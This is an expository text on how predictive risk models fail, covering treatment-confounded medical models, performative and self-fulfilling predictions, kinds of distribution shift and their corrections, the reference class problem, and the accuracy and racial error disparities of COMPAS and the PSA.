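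The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks, despite its lower AUC, because they weren't sure what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, which could lead a network to predict lower risk for pregnant patients. The regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight for asthma and change it.

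Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate but still readable model on data from 14,199 of the project's patients. It again assigned a lower risk to people with asthma, and it did the same for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the earlier study had missed. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

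A milder form of the same mistake can occur when doctors offer treatment to patients with high scores. Doing so assumes that the score is the patient's risk without treatment, as Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) point out in *Invited Commentary*. But some patients in the training data may have started treatment between the prediction and the outcome. Suppose a group's untreated risk is 20%, and half of its members start a drug that halves their risk. The records will show a risk of 15%, and a doctor who treats patients only at 20% or above will leave this group untreated. If trials have shown that the drug halves the risk, developers can work back from 15% to 20%, provided the people who took it were otherwise similar to those who didn't. Sperrin and colleagues consider corrections based on trials promising. They also expect causal modelling to help models work in new settings.

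### Predictions that change their own outcomes

A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce performative predictions, which influence the outcomes they forecast. Some performative predictions make themselves false. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), so many drivers take the route forecast to be fastest that it becomes congested.

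A predictive model is performative if the distribution of cases depends on which model people use. Each model θ then has its own distribution, D(θ), which is the pattern of inputs and outcomes that follows from the intervention do(use model θ). Developers who notice that the data have shifted usually retrain the model, but using the retrained model shifts the data again.

Suppose a group of borrowers has a default rate of 10% at the ordinary interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the default rate by 0.2 points through higher payments. The bank's first model predicts 10%, and 12% default. The bank retrains it to predict 12%, and 12.4% default. With further retraining, the predicted and actual rates both settle at 12.5%. The model is then *performatively stable*, meaning that retraining it on the data it produces would not change it. It is also perfectly calibrated,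 although a fifth of the defaults happen only because of the prediction.

Retraining settles here because the borrowers' response is mild. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles whenever small changes to the model have small enough effects on the data and the penalty for errors meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise it may never settle. Later work removed the restriction on how the data respond. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a method by Farina and Perdomo that always finds a stable mixture, meaning a set of models from which the user picks one at random.

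The most accurate model isn't always the stable one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each extra point in the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. A forecast of 75% is stable because the chance of heads is then also 75%. A forecast of 83% is further off, since the chance of heads is then only 77%, but its average squared error is slightly smaller because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. If heads stood for a borrower defaulting, a bank that cared only about its model's error would prefer the forecast that caused more defaults.

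In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how they respond to the prediction, but also shows that these accurate predictions are often undesirable.

### Better ranking, fewer survivors

A model can harm patients while its AUC improves. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. Because of the side effects, it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. A model trained on its records predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy, even though it works better on fast-growing tumours.

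With invented numbers for 200 patients, and radiotherapy that has no effect on slow-growing tumours, the results might be:

| | Predicted survival | Survivors when all were treated | Survivors under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40 | 20 |
| All 200 patients | 50% | 100 | 80 |

Under the new policy, 20 more people die, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The two groups' chances of survival are now further apart, so growth rate predicts better who will die.

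The proof covers a deliberately simple setting. Before using the model, the hospital treated everyone or no one. The model divides patients into two groups by a single feature, and the hospital then treats only the group whose score exceeds a threshold. The relative sizes of the groups stay the same. If the score is a chance of survival and treatment never reduces survival in either group, the AUC cannot fall.

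Whether the model does harm depends on the old policy. If the hospital used to treat everyone, patients are worse off whenever the group that loses treatment would have benefited from it. If it used to treat no one, a higher AUC means the newly treated patients are living longer. The model's AUC before deployment makes no difference, so even excellent external validation doesn't rule out harm. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases without assuming extreme treatment effects, including some in which the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

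They don't document a real hospital where this happened, but doctors do use some scores in a similar way. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that would probably be futile.

A calibration check would detect the problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But a model also loses its calibration when its use helps patients. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks, and a drug given to the high-risk group reduces the 40 heart attacks to 20. The model now overestimates risk and its AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60, even though its use prevented 20 heart attacks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after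 deployment has not changed treatment in any way that affects outcomes.

Retraining can hide the harm. If the cancer centre updated its model with the new records, the model would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. It would be calibrated and have an AUC of 0.71, but the centre would still withhold radiotherapy from the patients who benefit from it. In Perdomo's terms, the model would be performatively stable. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing a model's use directly by giving randomly chosen care-givers access to it and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other care-givers' patients.

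### Arrest as a cause of risk

Punishment can also change the outcome that a score predicts. Many tools for predicting reoffending ask about a person's attitudes to crime, past behaviour and friends. In *Criminogenic or Criminalized?*, Prins (2019) used data on 503 boys to test whether arrests and convictions make these risk factors worse. Researchers recruited the boys from public schools in Pittsburgh in the late 1980s and followed them from age 7 to 28, according to Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *What Do Criminal Justice Risk Assessments Actually Assess?*. In each survey, the boys reported what they thought of acts such as stealing and fighting, how often they had done them, and how many of their friends had.

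Boys who are already heading for trouble are more likely to be arrested, so simply comparing arrested boys with the others would reveal little about the effect of arrest. Prins therefore weighted the data to make the boys who had been arrested resemble the others in their recorded histories, including school performance, mental health and neighbourhood. A second method also controlled for stable, unmeasured differences between the boys. In both analyses, arrests and convictions led to higher levels of antisocial attitudes, behaviour and friendships later. Neither method can fully rule out that a change in a boy's life, such as joining a gang, led to both the arrest and the new attitudes.

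*Does contact with the justice system deter or promote future delinquency?*, a study of British twins, supports the same conclusion. Identical twins who had spent a night in jail or prison became more delinquent between the ages of 12 and 18 than their co-twins who had not. This comparison removes differences in genes and family background, but not all other differences between the twins.

The evidence is mixed. *Under the radar or under arrest* (2019) found that some justice system interventions were associated with less offending afterwards. But boys in every group that had contact with the justice system were more likely to be arrested during the study than boys with no contact, after accounting for self-reported offences. If the label is rearrest, contact with the system may therefore raise a person's recorded risk without making them commit more crimes.

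Prins concludes that the risk factors for reoffending, which partly reflect earlier punishment, differ from the risk factors for getting into trouble in the first place, and warns against extending these tools uncritically to policing, bail and sentencing. A judge also can't use a single score to compare sentences. Suppose half of the past defendants with a certain score went to prison, half got probation, and 40% of the whole group were rearrested. The score would be 40% whether the rearrest rate was 50% after prison and 30% after probation, or the reverse. Calculating a separate rate for each group would help, but judges don't hand out sentences at random, so the difference would partly reflect whom they chose to imprison.

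### When current policy is the right assumption

Some decisions still need a forecast that assumes existing practice will continue. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a 2017 talk by Caruana, describes the lower risk for asthma patients as "not necessarily right or wrong" and mentions an insurance company. An insurer estimating next year's payouts on life policies would want the death rate under the care patients will actually receive. In the invented example, that rate is 5%, and using the 20% figure would lead the insurer to set aside four times as much money as it needs for these patients. Likewise, a county planning how many jail staff to hire can use a forecast of rearrests even if earlier arrests caused some of them.

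Setting money aside doesn't change who gets intensive care, just as taking an umbrella doesn't change whether it rains. But if the insurer stopped paying for that care because of the 5% estimate, the estimate would become dangerously wrong.

The difference between prediction and causation is therefore partly a difference between predictions under different policies. *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?* notes that causal inference can count as predicting the value an outcome would have under a certain supposition. An ordinary learning algorithm could make such predictions if its training data came from a suitable experiment. If the hospitals had sent home a random share of their asthma patients, a model trained on those patients' records would have found the 20% death rate. But such an experiment would have killed people, and Caruana and colleagues point out that changing or randomising patients'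 care to collect better data is usually unethical.

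## What it means for a case to lie outside the training distribution

Pneumonia patients with asthma had a low death rate only while hospitals sent them to intensive care. A hospital that changed this policy would have changed the relation between the model's inputs and the outcome. Populations also age, infections spread, and police start making arrests for things they used to ignore, whether or not anyone uses a model. Each of these changes produces *distribution shift*, a difference between the training distribution and the distribution of cases the model is used on. What has changed determines how much harm the shift does and whether anyone can repair it.

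### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for a case's inputs and y for its outcome. The training distribution gives every combination of the two a probability, and there are two ways to split that probability into factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

P(x) describes how common each kind of case is, and P(y | x) describes how often cases of that kind have the outcome. P(y) is the base rate, and P(x | y) describes how the inputs are distributed among people with the outcome and among people without it. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines each kind of shift as a change in one of these distributions while another stays fixed. In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. In *label shift*, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. In *concept shift*, P(y | x) changes but P(x) does not, so the same inputs now relate to the outcome differently.

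| | Sentencing | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Defendants get younger, but the chance of rearrest at each age stays the same. | A hospital starts treating older patients, but the risk at each age stays the same. |
| Label shift | Rearrests halve, but the people rearrested have the same mix of ages and records as before. | Pneumonia spreads in winter, but looks the same on X-rays. |
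| Concept shift | Police start making arrests for an offence they used to ignore, so people with the same record face a higher chance of rearrest. | Doctors adopt a broader definition of sepsis, so the same chart now counts as a case. |

Label shift also changes P(y | x), so it overlaps with concept shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model whose only input is a cough. A cough is normally weak evidence of pneumonia, but in an epidemic many more of the people who cough have it, even though the disease hasn't changed. The term "concept shift" is therefore most useful for changes in P(y | x) that a new base rate can't explain. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, add a separate category, conditional shift, for changes in P(x | y), as when a new scanner makes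 the same tumour look different.

Lipton and colleagues consider label shift a reasonable assumption for diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms, and a disease that becomes more common often still causes the same ones. In sentencing, the inputs (age, past arrests) come before the outcome, so covariate shift may be the more natural starting point. Tasche (2026) writes in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* that these two assumptions are probably the most popular because they are intuitive and easy to compute with, but that critics find them insufficient on their own. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that in clinical data several kinds of shift occur together more often than not. For example, new eligibility rules for a study could change the mix of patients, the base rate and the relation between inputs and outcome at once.

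### The same model at a lower base rate

In the 1,000-person example, when the base rate fell from 10% to 2%, the model produced 12 correct flags and 98 false alarms, and its positive predictive value fell from 40% to about 11%. The risk among people without a flag also fell, from 4.7% to 0.9%. This is label shift, because the base rate changed but the model still flagged 60% of the people who would have the outcome and 10% of those who wouldn't.

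The model's AUC is still 0.75, so it distinguishes the two groups as well as before. But a judge or doctor who continues to read a flag as a 40% risk overestimates the risk nearly fourfold.

Anyone who knows the new base rate can correct the scores without retraining the model. The correction uses Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

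odds given a flag = odds at the base rate × P(flag | outcome) / P(flag | no outcome)

The last ratio is 0.6 / 0.1, or 6. At a base rate of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying by 6 gives 6 to 9, a risk of 40%. At 2%, the odds are 1 to 49, which become 6 to 49, a risk of 11%. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) point out in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* that developers often create label shift themselves by training on roughly equal numbers of sick and healthy people when the disease is rare. The same correction works in that case.

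Outcomes can take months to arrive, so the new base rate is often unknown. Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate it from the model's outputs alone. If the base rate is b and the detection rates hold, the share of people with flags is

0.6b + 0.1(1 − b)

If staff now flag 11% of people, the base rate b must be 2%. This method works even if the model's scores are badly calibrated, as long as the model flags people with the outcome at a different rate from people without it. But the method needs many cases. With 1,000 people, chance variation in the number of flags would typically move the estimate by about two percentage points, which is as large as the base rate.

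Another method alternates between correcting the scores and re-estimating the base rate. It uses the model's probabilities directly. If these are miscalibrated, even unlimited data may not lead to the right base rate, as *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) warns. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) calibrates the model first to address this problem.

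All of this depends on the shift being label shift. If the number of flags fell because the mix of people changed, and a flag still means a 40% risk, then 1,000 people with 110 flags will have about 86 outcomes rather than 20. The number of flags is the same in both cases. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes the general point that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Telling them apart here requires following up the 110 flagged people to see whether about 12 have the outcome (label shift) or about 44 (covariate shift).

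### What reweighting can and can't repair

If a model has captured P(y | x) correctly, covariate shift doesn't make any of its predictions wrong. Its overall accuracy may still fall, because the new population may contain more people whose outcomes are hard to predict. Covariate shift is a bigger problem when the model is too simple to capture the whole relation. A straight line fitted mostly to young people may estimate their risks well but misestimate those of older people, who had little influence on the fit.

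The usual remedy is importance weighting, in which developers retrain the model and count each old case in proportion to how much more common such cases are in the new setting:

weight = P(x) in the new setting / P(x) in the training data

Suppose 90% of 1,000 training cases are under 40, but only half the people in the new setting are. To match the new setting, each younger case gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and each older case gets 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. The 100 older cases together now count as much as the 900 younger ones. Averages over the weighted data are less precise, about as noisy as averages over 360 unweighted cases.

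Dockès and colleagues tested this by predicting who smoked among participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained models on 90,000 people and tested them on 9,000 whose ages could differ from those in the training data. Reweighting helped a simple linear model but made a more flexible one worse, because the flexible model had already captured the relation at all ages and the weights only added noise. This result also contradicts the intuition that simple models are safer when conditions change.

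Reweighting old records can't correct for concept shift, because they contain only the old relation between inputs and outcomes. If police start making arrests for a new kind of offence, counting some past defendants more heavily won't reveal who will be arrested for it. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any method that learns from data, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how inputs relate to outcomes. Developers need outcomes from the new setting. A modest number may be enough to recalibrate the model if risks have changed but their order has not, as with Ohlin's yearly corrections to the Illinois parole table. But if patients who used to be at low risk are now at high risk and share a score with patients whose risk hasn't changed, recalibration can't help, and developers need a new model or new inputs.

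Concept shift can also come from something missing in the records. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the prevalence of changes in P(y | x) in tabular data, the form most risk models use, to missing variables and hidden confounders. Suppose that among defendants with a certain age and record, 20% of those with a home and 60% of those without one are rearrested. In a county where 10% of them are homeless, the overall rate is 24%. In a county where half are homeless, it is 40%. A model without housing data faces concept shift when it is moved from one county to the other. If the courts recorded housing and the model used it, the same move would be covariate shift.

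Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to find out which repair a model needs. One of their examples predicts from census data whether people have jobs. A model trained in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Their method divides such a drop into three parts:

- Maryland may have more of the people whose employment was already hard to predict in West Virginia. Reweighting can help with these.
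- People who look the same in the census may have jobs at different rates in the two states. This calls for new data or extra inputs.
- Maryland may have kinds of people who were rare or absent in West Virginia. Somebody would have to survey them.

Measuring the change in P(y | x) requires people of the same kind in both states, so the change can't be measured for kinds of people found only in Maryland.

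### Inputs with no training cases near them

Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart failure model trained only on men. To reweight its data for a population that includes women, developers would have to divide by zero.

A model trained only on men would still produce a score for a woman. Similarly, suppose a logistic regression is fitted to data on defendants aged 18 to 40, whose chance of rearrest falls from 50% to 30% over that range. For a 70-year-old, the formula gives 12%. A formula that followed the same curve up to 40 and stayed flat afterwards would give 30%, but it would fit every training case equally well, so the training data can't show which estimate is better.

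This problem is separate from distribution shift. In the label shift example, the base rate fell to a fifth of its old value, but everyone the model assessed was of a familiar kind. Conversely, a patient with a very rare condition may come from the training distribution and still resemble none of the training cases. A distribution describes a population, so calling a single case "out of distribution" is slightly imprecise. Researchers also disagree about which distribution they mean. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that most researchers use the phrase for cases that belong to none of the categories in the training data, such as a scan showing a disease for which the model has no label. Others also include cases such as a familiar disease imaged on an unfamiliar scanner.

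A case can lie outside the training distribution even if each of its features is common in the training data, because the combination may be new. The data may include many 19-year-olds and many defendants with fifteen prior convictions, but no 19-year-old with fifteen. Checking each input against its usual range would miss this. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have 1,048,576 possible combinations, so 10,000 records cover less than 1% of them. For a new combination, a model that sums weighted inputs still adds one contribution for age and another for convictions. That gives the right answer only if past convictions have the same effect at 19 as at 50, which the training data may not show.

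### Is almost every new case an extrapolation?

People often say that models are reliable when they interpolate between the cases they were built on and unreliable when they extrapolate beyond them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, test this idea using a standard definition, under which a new case is an interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training cases. With two inputs, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points.

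With many inputs, hardly anything lies inside it. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is close to its surface: in a ball with 100 dimensions, more than 99% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that generalising from such data therefore requires extrapolation even without any shift. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions. A new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the number of training points exceeds roughly

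2^(d/2) / d

For 20 dimensions this is about 50 points, and for 100 dimensions it is about 11 trillion. These figures are rough because the theorem concerns the limit as d grows. Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues described each picture in three standard collections by 30 numbers taken from inside a trained network. In every collection, at most about 14% of the test pictures fell inside the hull.

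Image models still do very well on test pictures outside the hull, so lying outside it is not in itself a warning sign. But those pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures, so the results don't show that a model will do well everywhere outside the hull. A point just beyond the rubber band and a point a thousand times further away both count as extrapolation. A case inside the hull can also be unfamiliar. If all the training cases are newborns and 80-year-olds, a 40-year-old is an interpolation but resembles none of them.

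Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes part of the argument. He found that the activity in a typical network's last hidden layer can be described with only a few dimensions, and that most test cases do lie inside the hull in that smaller space. But he also concludes that the hull is probably the wrong criterion, so the two papers agree on the practical question. The issue matters mostly for models that take scans or whole medical records as input. A checklist like the PSA, with nine items, has too few dimensions for this to be much of a problem.

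### Unlike in what respect?

If we call a case unusual when few training cases lie near it, the result depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose a hospital's tumours have diameters spread evenly between 1 and 3 centimetres. If the hospital records volumes instead, the same tumours are nine times as dense around the smallest volumes as around the largest, because an extra millimetre of diameter adds much more volume to a large tumour than to a small one. A program that flags cases in sparse regions would then flag the large tumours.

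*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that re-describing continuous data, without losing any information, can make any point look as typical or as anomalous as desired, even to someone who knows the distribution perfectly. A method for finding unusual cases therefore needs prior knowledge about which differences count.

Philosophers call the general difficulty the *reference class problem*. To estimate one person's risk, a statistician has to group that person with others and count outcomes, but everyone belongs to many groups. *On Individual Risk* (2014) discusses how likely a man called Sam is to die in the next 12 months. Sam shares his age with many people, his age and blood pressure with fewer, and all his characteristics with nobody. His risk depends on which characteristics the statistician selects. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance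 of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, points out that valid medical models can give the same person very different risks when they use different risk factors.

Calibration doesn't settle which figure is right, because a model that groups people by age and one that groups them by blood pressure can both be calibrated. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that expecting a calibrated score to mean the same thing for every individual presumes a solution to the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) replies that there is no real problem, since users can choose a method calibrated for the groups they care about.

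That answer is sensible for an insurer or a hospital, which deals with thousands of cases. If two models disagree about a large group, the group's outcomes will show which model is further off. But the answer helps less when the group has no outcomes yet. A 60-year-old with pneumonia in a newly opened hospital belongs to one group with thousands of records (60-year-olds with pneumonia) and another with none (patients of this hospital). Every new case is the first of its kind under some description, so calling a case unlike the training data means judging that the difference matters for the outcome.

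### Induction, grue and no free lunch

We can't make that judgement from records alone. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that all inferences from past to future rely on nature being uniform. Logic doesn't guarantee this, because we can suppose without contradiction that nature will change. Experience can't establish it either, because the future's resemblance to the past so far is evidence only if we already assume that the resemblance will continue.

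Nelson Goodman added in the 1950s that uniformity wouldn't be enough, because any set of observations fits many patterns. He defined a thing as "grue" if somebody examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two patterns give conflicting predictions for emeralds first examined after the date. Likewise, the two formulas for the 70-year-old defendant agree up to the age of 40 and then diverge. The bend in one of them might be real, even though it looks artificial.

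The computer scientist David Wolpert gave this worry a mathematical form in the 1990s with his no-free-lunch theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with a person who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Over three mornings there are eight possible sequences. Any prediction rule will be right on all three mornings in one sequence, on two mornings in three sequences, on one morning in three sequences, and on no mornings in one sequence. Averaged over all eight, every rule is right half the time, so a rule that predicts the opposite of the pattern so far does as well as one that continues it. Wolpert's theorem extends this result to learning algorithms in general, judged on inputs that were not in their training data.

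The no-free-lunch theorem assumes that every possible relation between inputs and outcomes is equally likely. This assumption is drastic because it means that training cases carry no information about new ones. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years and is still as likely to be green as blue tomorrow. Under this assumption, all algorithms are naturally equally bad. Wolpert replied that people who prefer a different assumption have to justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reasonably answer that Wolpert also has to justify his own assumption and has not done so.

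No algorithm that works from data alone does well in every situation where some other algorithm would. Each one has an inductive bias, meaning it extends some patterns rather than others. Logistic regression extends smooth curves, which is why it predicted 12% for the 70-year-old.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the bias should be an explicit choice. Many standard methods require the user to supply data and a set of candidate formulas, and mathematicians can prove that with enough data such a method will do nearly as well as the best formula in the set. This makes it reasonable to use the method without any view about nature as a whole. But the usual proofs cover only new cases from the training distribution, so a user who moves a model elsewhere needs a further assumption. That assumption will need support in turn, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this may lead to an endless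 regress. But it can at least be more specific than the assumption that nature is uniform. A hospital that borrows a pneumonia model may only have to assume that pneumonia looks the same on its own X-rays as on the training X-rays, and it can check that against patients whose diagnosis its doctors have confirmed.

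## Sentencing and bail scores: their accuracy and their failures when populations change

A court that uses a risk score developed elsewhere has to assume more than a hospital that uses a pneumonia model developed elsewhere. The court must assume that defendants of the same age and record behave much as they did where the score's developers collected their data, and that the police treat them in much the same way. COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), two of the best-known American tools, both depend on these assumptions.

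### What the two tools take in and produce

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program that Northpointe, now called equivant, released in 1998. Defendants answer 137 questions after their arrest. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* cites questions about whether a parent ever went to jail or prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. The program produces scores from 1 to 10 for general reoffending, violent reoffending and failure to appear in court. It labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The scores are deciles, so they give a rank rather than a probability. A score of 8 puts a defendant above about 70% of a comparison group, whatever that group's rate of reoffending.

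Most of the 137 items on equivant's questionnaire apparently have no effect on the risk score. According to the company's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the risk model has only six inputs, and the great majority of the items concern a defendant's needs. The company keeps the formula secret, so outsiders can't easily check this.

Broward County, Florida, uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Elsewhere, judges see risk scores at sentencing. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) listed nine states where this happened, including Wisconsin. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the practice within limits in *State v. Loomis* (2016).

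The PSA's formula is public, and its nine facts concern only a defendant's age, current charge and court record. Besides the attendance score, the PSA has a score for new arrests that uses seven of the facts, including age and any earlier sentence to incarceration. A third calculation produces a yes-or-no "violence flag". APPR explains that each local court system has to write its own Release Conditions Matrix, a table that matches scores to release conditions. Two defendants with identical scores can therefore face different conditions in different counties.

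### Arrests, crimes and missing outcomes

Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the COMPAS score as a prediction of a new offence within two years. But nobody has a list of all offences, so researchers test the score against arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a hearing. Under this definition, an arrest for driving with an expired licence counts as much as an arrest for robbery.

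Suppose half of the released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime. The police catch 40% of them in one neighbourhood and 60% in the other, where they patrol more, so the rearrest rates are 20% and 30%. A model with any input that differs between the neighbourhoods will learn to give higher scores in the second, and it can be perfectly calibrated for rearrest but wrong about reoffending. Sharad Goel, a computational social scientist, says in Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?* that rearrests for minor crimes depend on where the police are, and that policing is concentrated in minority neighbourhoods.

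Other outcomes are missing altogether. If a defendant stays in jail until trial, the records don't show whether that person would have come to court if released. Suppose 100 defendants have the same record, and a judge detains the 40 who seem least likely to return. Of the 60 released, 12 miss a hearing. If 20 of the 40 detained defendants would also have missed one, the risk for the whole group is 32%, but a model trained only on the released defendants would estimate 20%. Developers can't correct for the judge's impressions because they aren't in the data. The pneumonia records had a similar gap, since they didn't show what happened to asthma patients sent home.

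In one of its analyses, ProPublica removed people from the count while they were locked up. This corrects for the time they spent behind bars, but it can't show what they would have done outside.

### Unequal errors at equal scores

Angwin and colleagues, who published their investigation in the news outlet ProPublica, compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 with their later records. They treated medium and high scores as a flag. The counts that ProPublica published give the following picture:

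| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| Flagged, among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among people flagged | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged as higher risk, while white defendants who were arrested again were much more likely than black ones to have received a low score.

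Northpointe replied, citing the last row, that a fair flag has the same positive predictive value for every group and that COMPAS came close to that standard. Other researchers defended the tool because it was calibrated within each group, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate.

A score generally cannot have both equal predictive value and equal error rates across groups whose base rates differ. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived this from the definitions. For each group, FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR), where p is the base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value, FNR is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool misses, and FPR is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags. If COMPAS had a positive predictive value of 60% and caught 60% of future arrests in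 both groups, then with base rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, it would still flag about 42% of the black defendants with no new arrest and 26% of the white ones. Only equal base rates or perfect predictions would remove the conflict, apart from useless cases such as a tool that flags nobody.

The theorem takes the base rates as given, but they are rates of arrest, not of crime. If heavier policing explains part of the gap between 51% and 39%, a calibrated score counts that part as a difference in how dangerous defendants are. The Broward records can't show how large that part is. Measuring it would require a study of how crimes lead to arrests.

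The same disagreement came up in Pennsylvania, where the parole board began consulting machine-learning forecasts in 2013. Chicago Booth's *Who Is Most Likely to Commit Another Crime?* reports that the board stopped in late 2019, after the state's corrections department raised concerns about racial bias. The tool's designer, Richard Berk, answered that black and white parolees had comparable rates of rearrest, a defence similar to Northpointe's.

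ProPublica also found that only 20% of the people flagged as likely to commit a violent crime were later arrested for one. This is a poor result, but violent rearrests are uncommon. About 11% of defendants in the county data had one within two years, so flagged people were rearrested for violent crimes at nearly twice the average rate.

ProPublica's COMPAS data contained a mistake that went unnoticed for three years, while researchers used them in many studies. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they did. As a result, the data included over 40% too many reoffenders, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error rates probably remain unequal after the correction, because ProPublica calculated them separately for people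 with and without a new arrest. But the positive predictive value falls, from 61% to about 52% if the extra reoffenders had scores like those of the other reoffenders.

### Lay people against COMPAS

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than people with no training. They wrote short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from the ProPublica data, listing each defendant's sex, age, current charge and previous offences. They recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read 50 descriptions, predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, and learned after every answer whether it was right.

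The average participant was right 62% of the time, with individuals ranging from 38% to 80%. Twenty participants assessed each defendant, and their majority vote was right in 67% of cases. Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reported that COMPAS was right in 65.2%, and that its difference from the majority vote could be due to chance. A second group of participants also learned each defendant's race, and their majority vote was right 66.5% of the time. Both groups' errors differed by race in the same direction as those of COMPAS.

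Dressel and Farid also fitted their own models. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, their logistic regression using the seven facts in the descriptions was 66.6% accurate, and a version using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

In its reply, equivant objected that Dressel and Farid had probably tested the two-feature model on the data used to build it. This objection is weak because a model with two weights has little room to overfit thousands of cases. The company had a stronger case for requesting external validation, since all the defendants came from one county. It also argued that matching a crowd's accuracy confirmed that COMPAS was valid, because pooling many judgements is known to work well. Even if that is so, a county paying for the software might reasonably expect it to be more accurate than a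 crowd.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) suspected in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. Unlike the participants, judges rarely find out what happened to the defendants they released, and they have to pick out the relevant facts from long files. About half the defendants in the sample reoffended, so participants also didn't have to predict a rare outcome.

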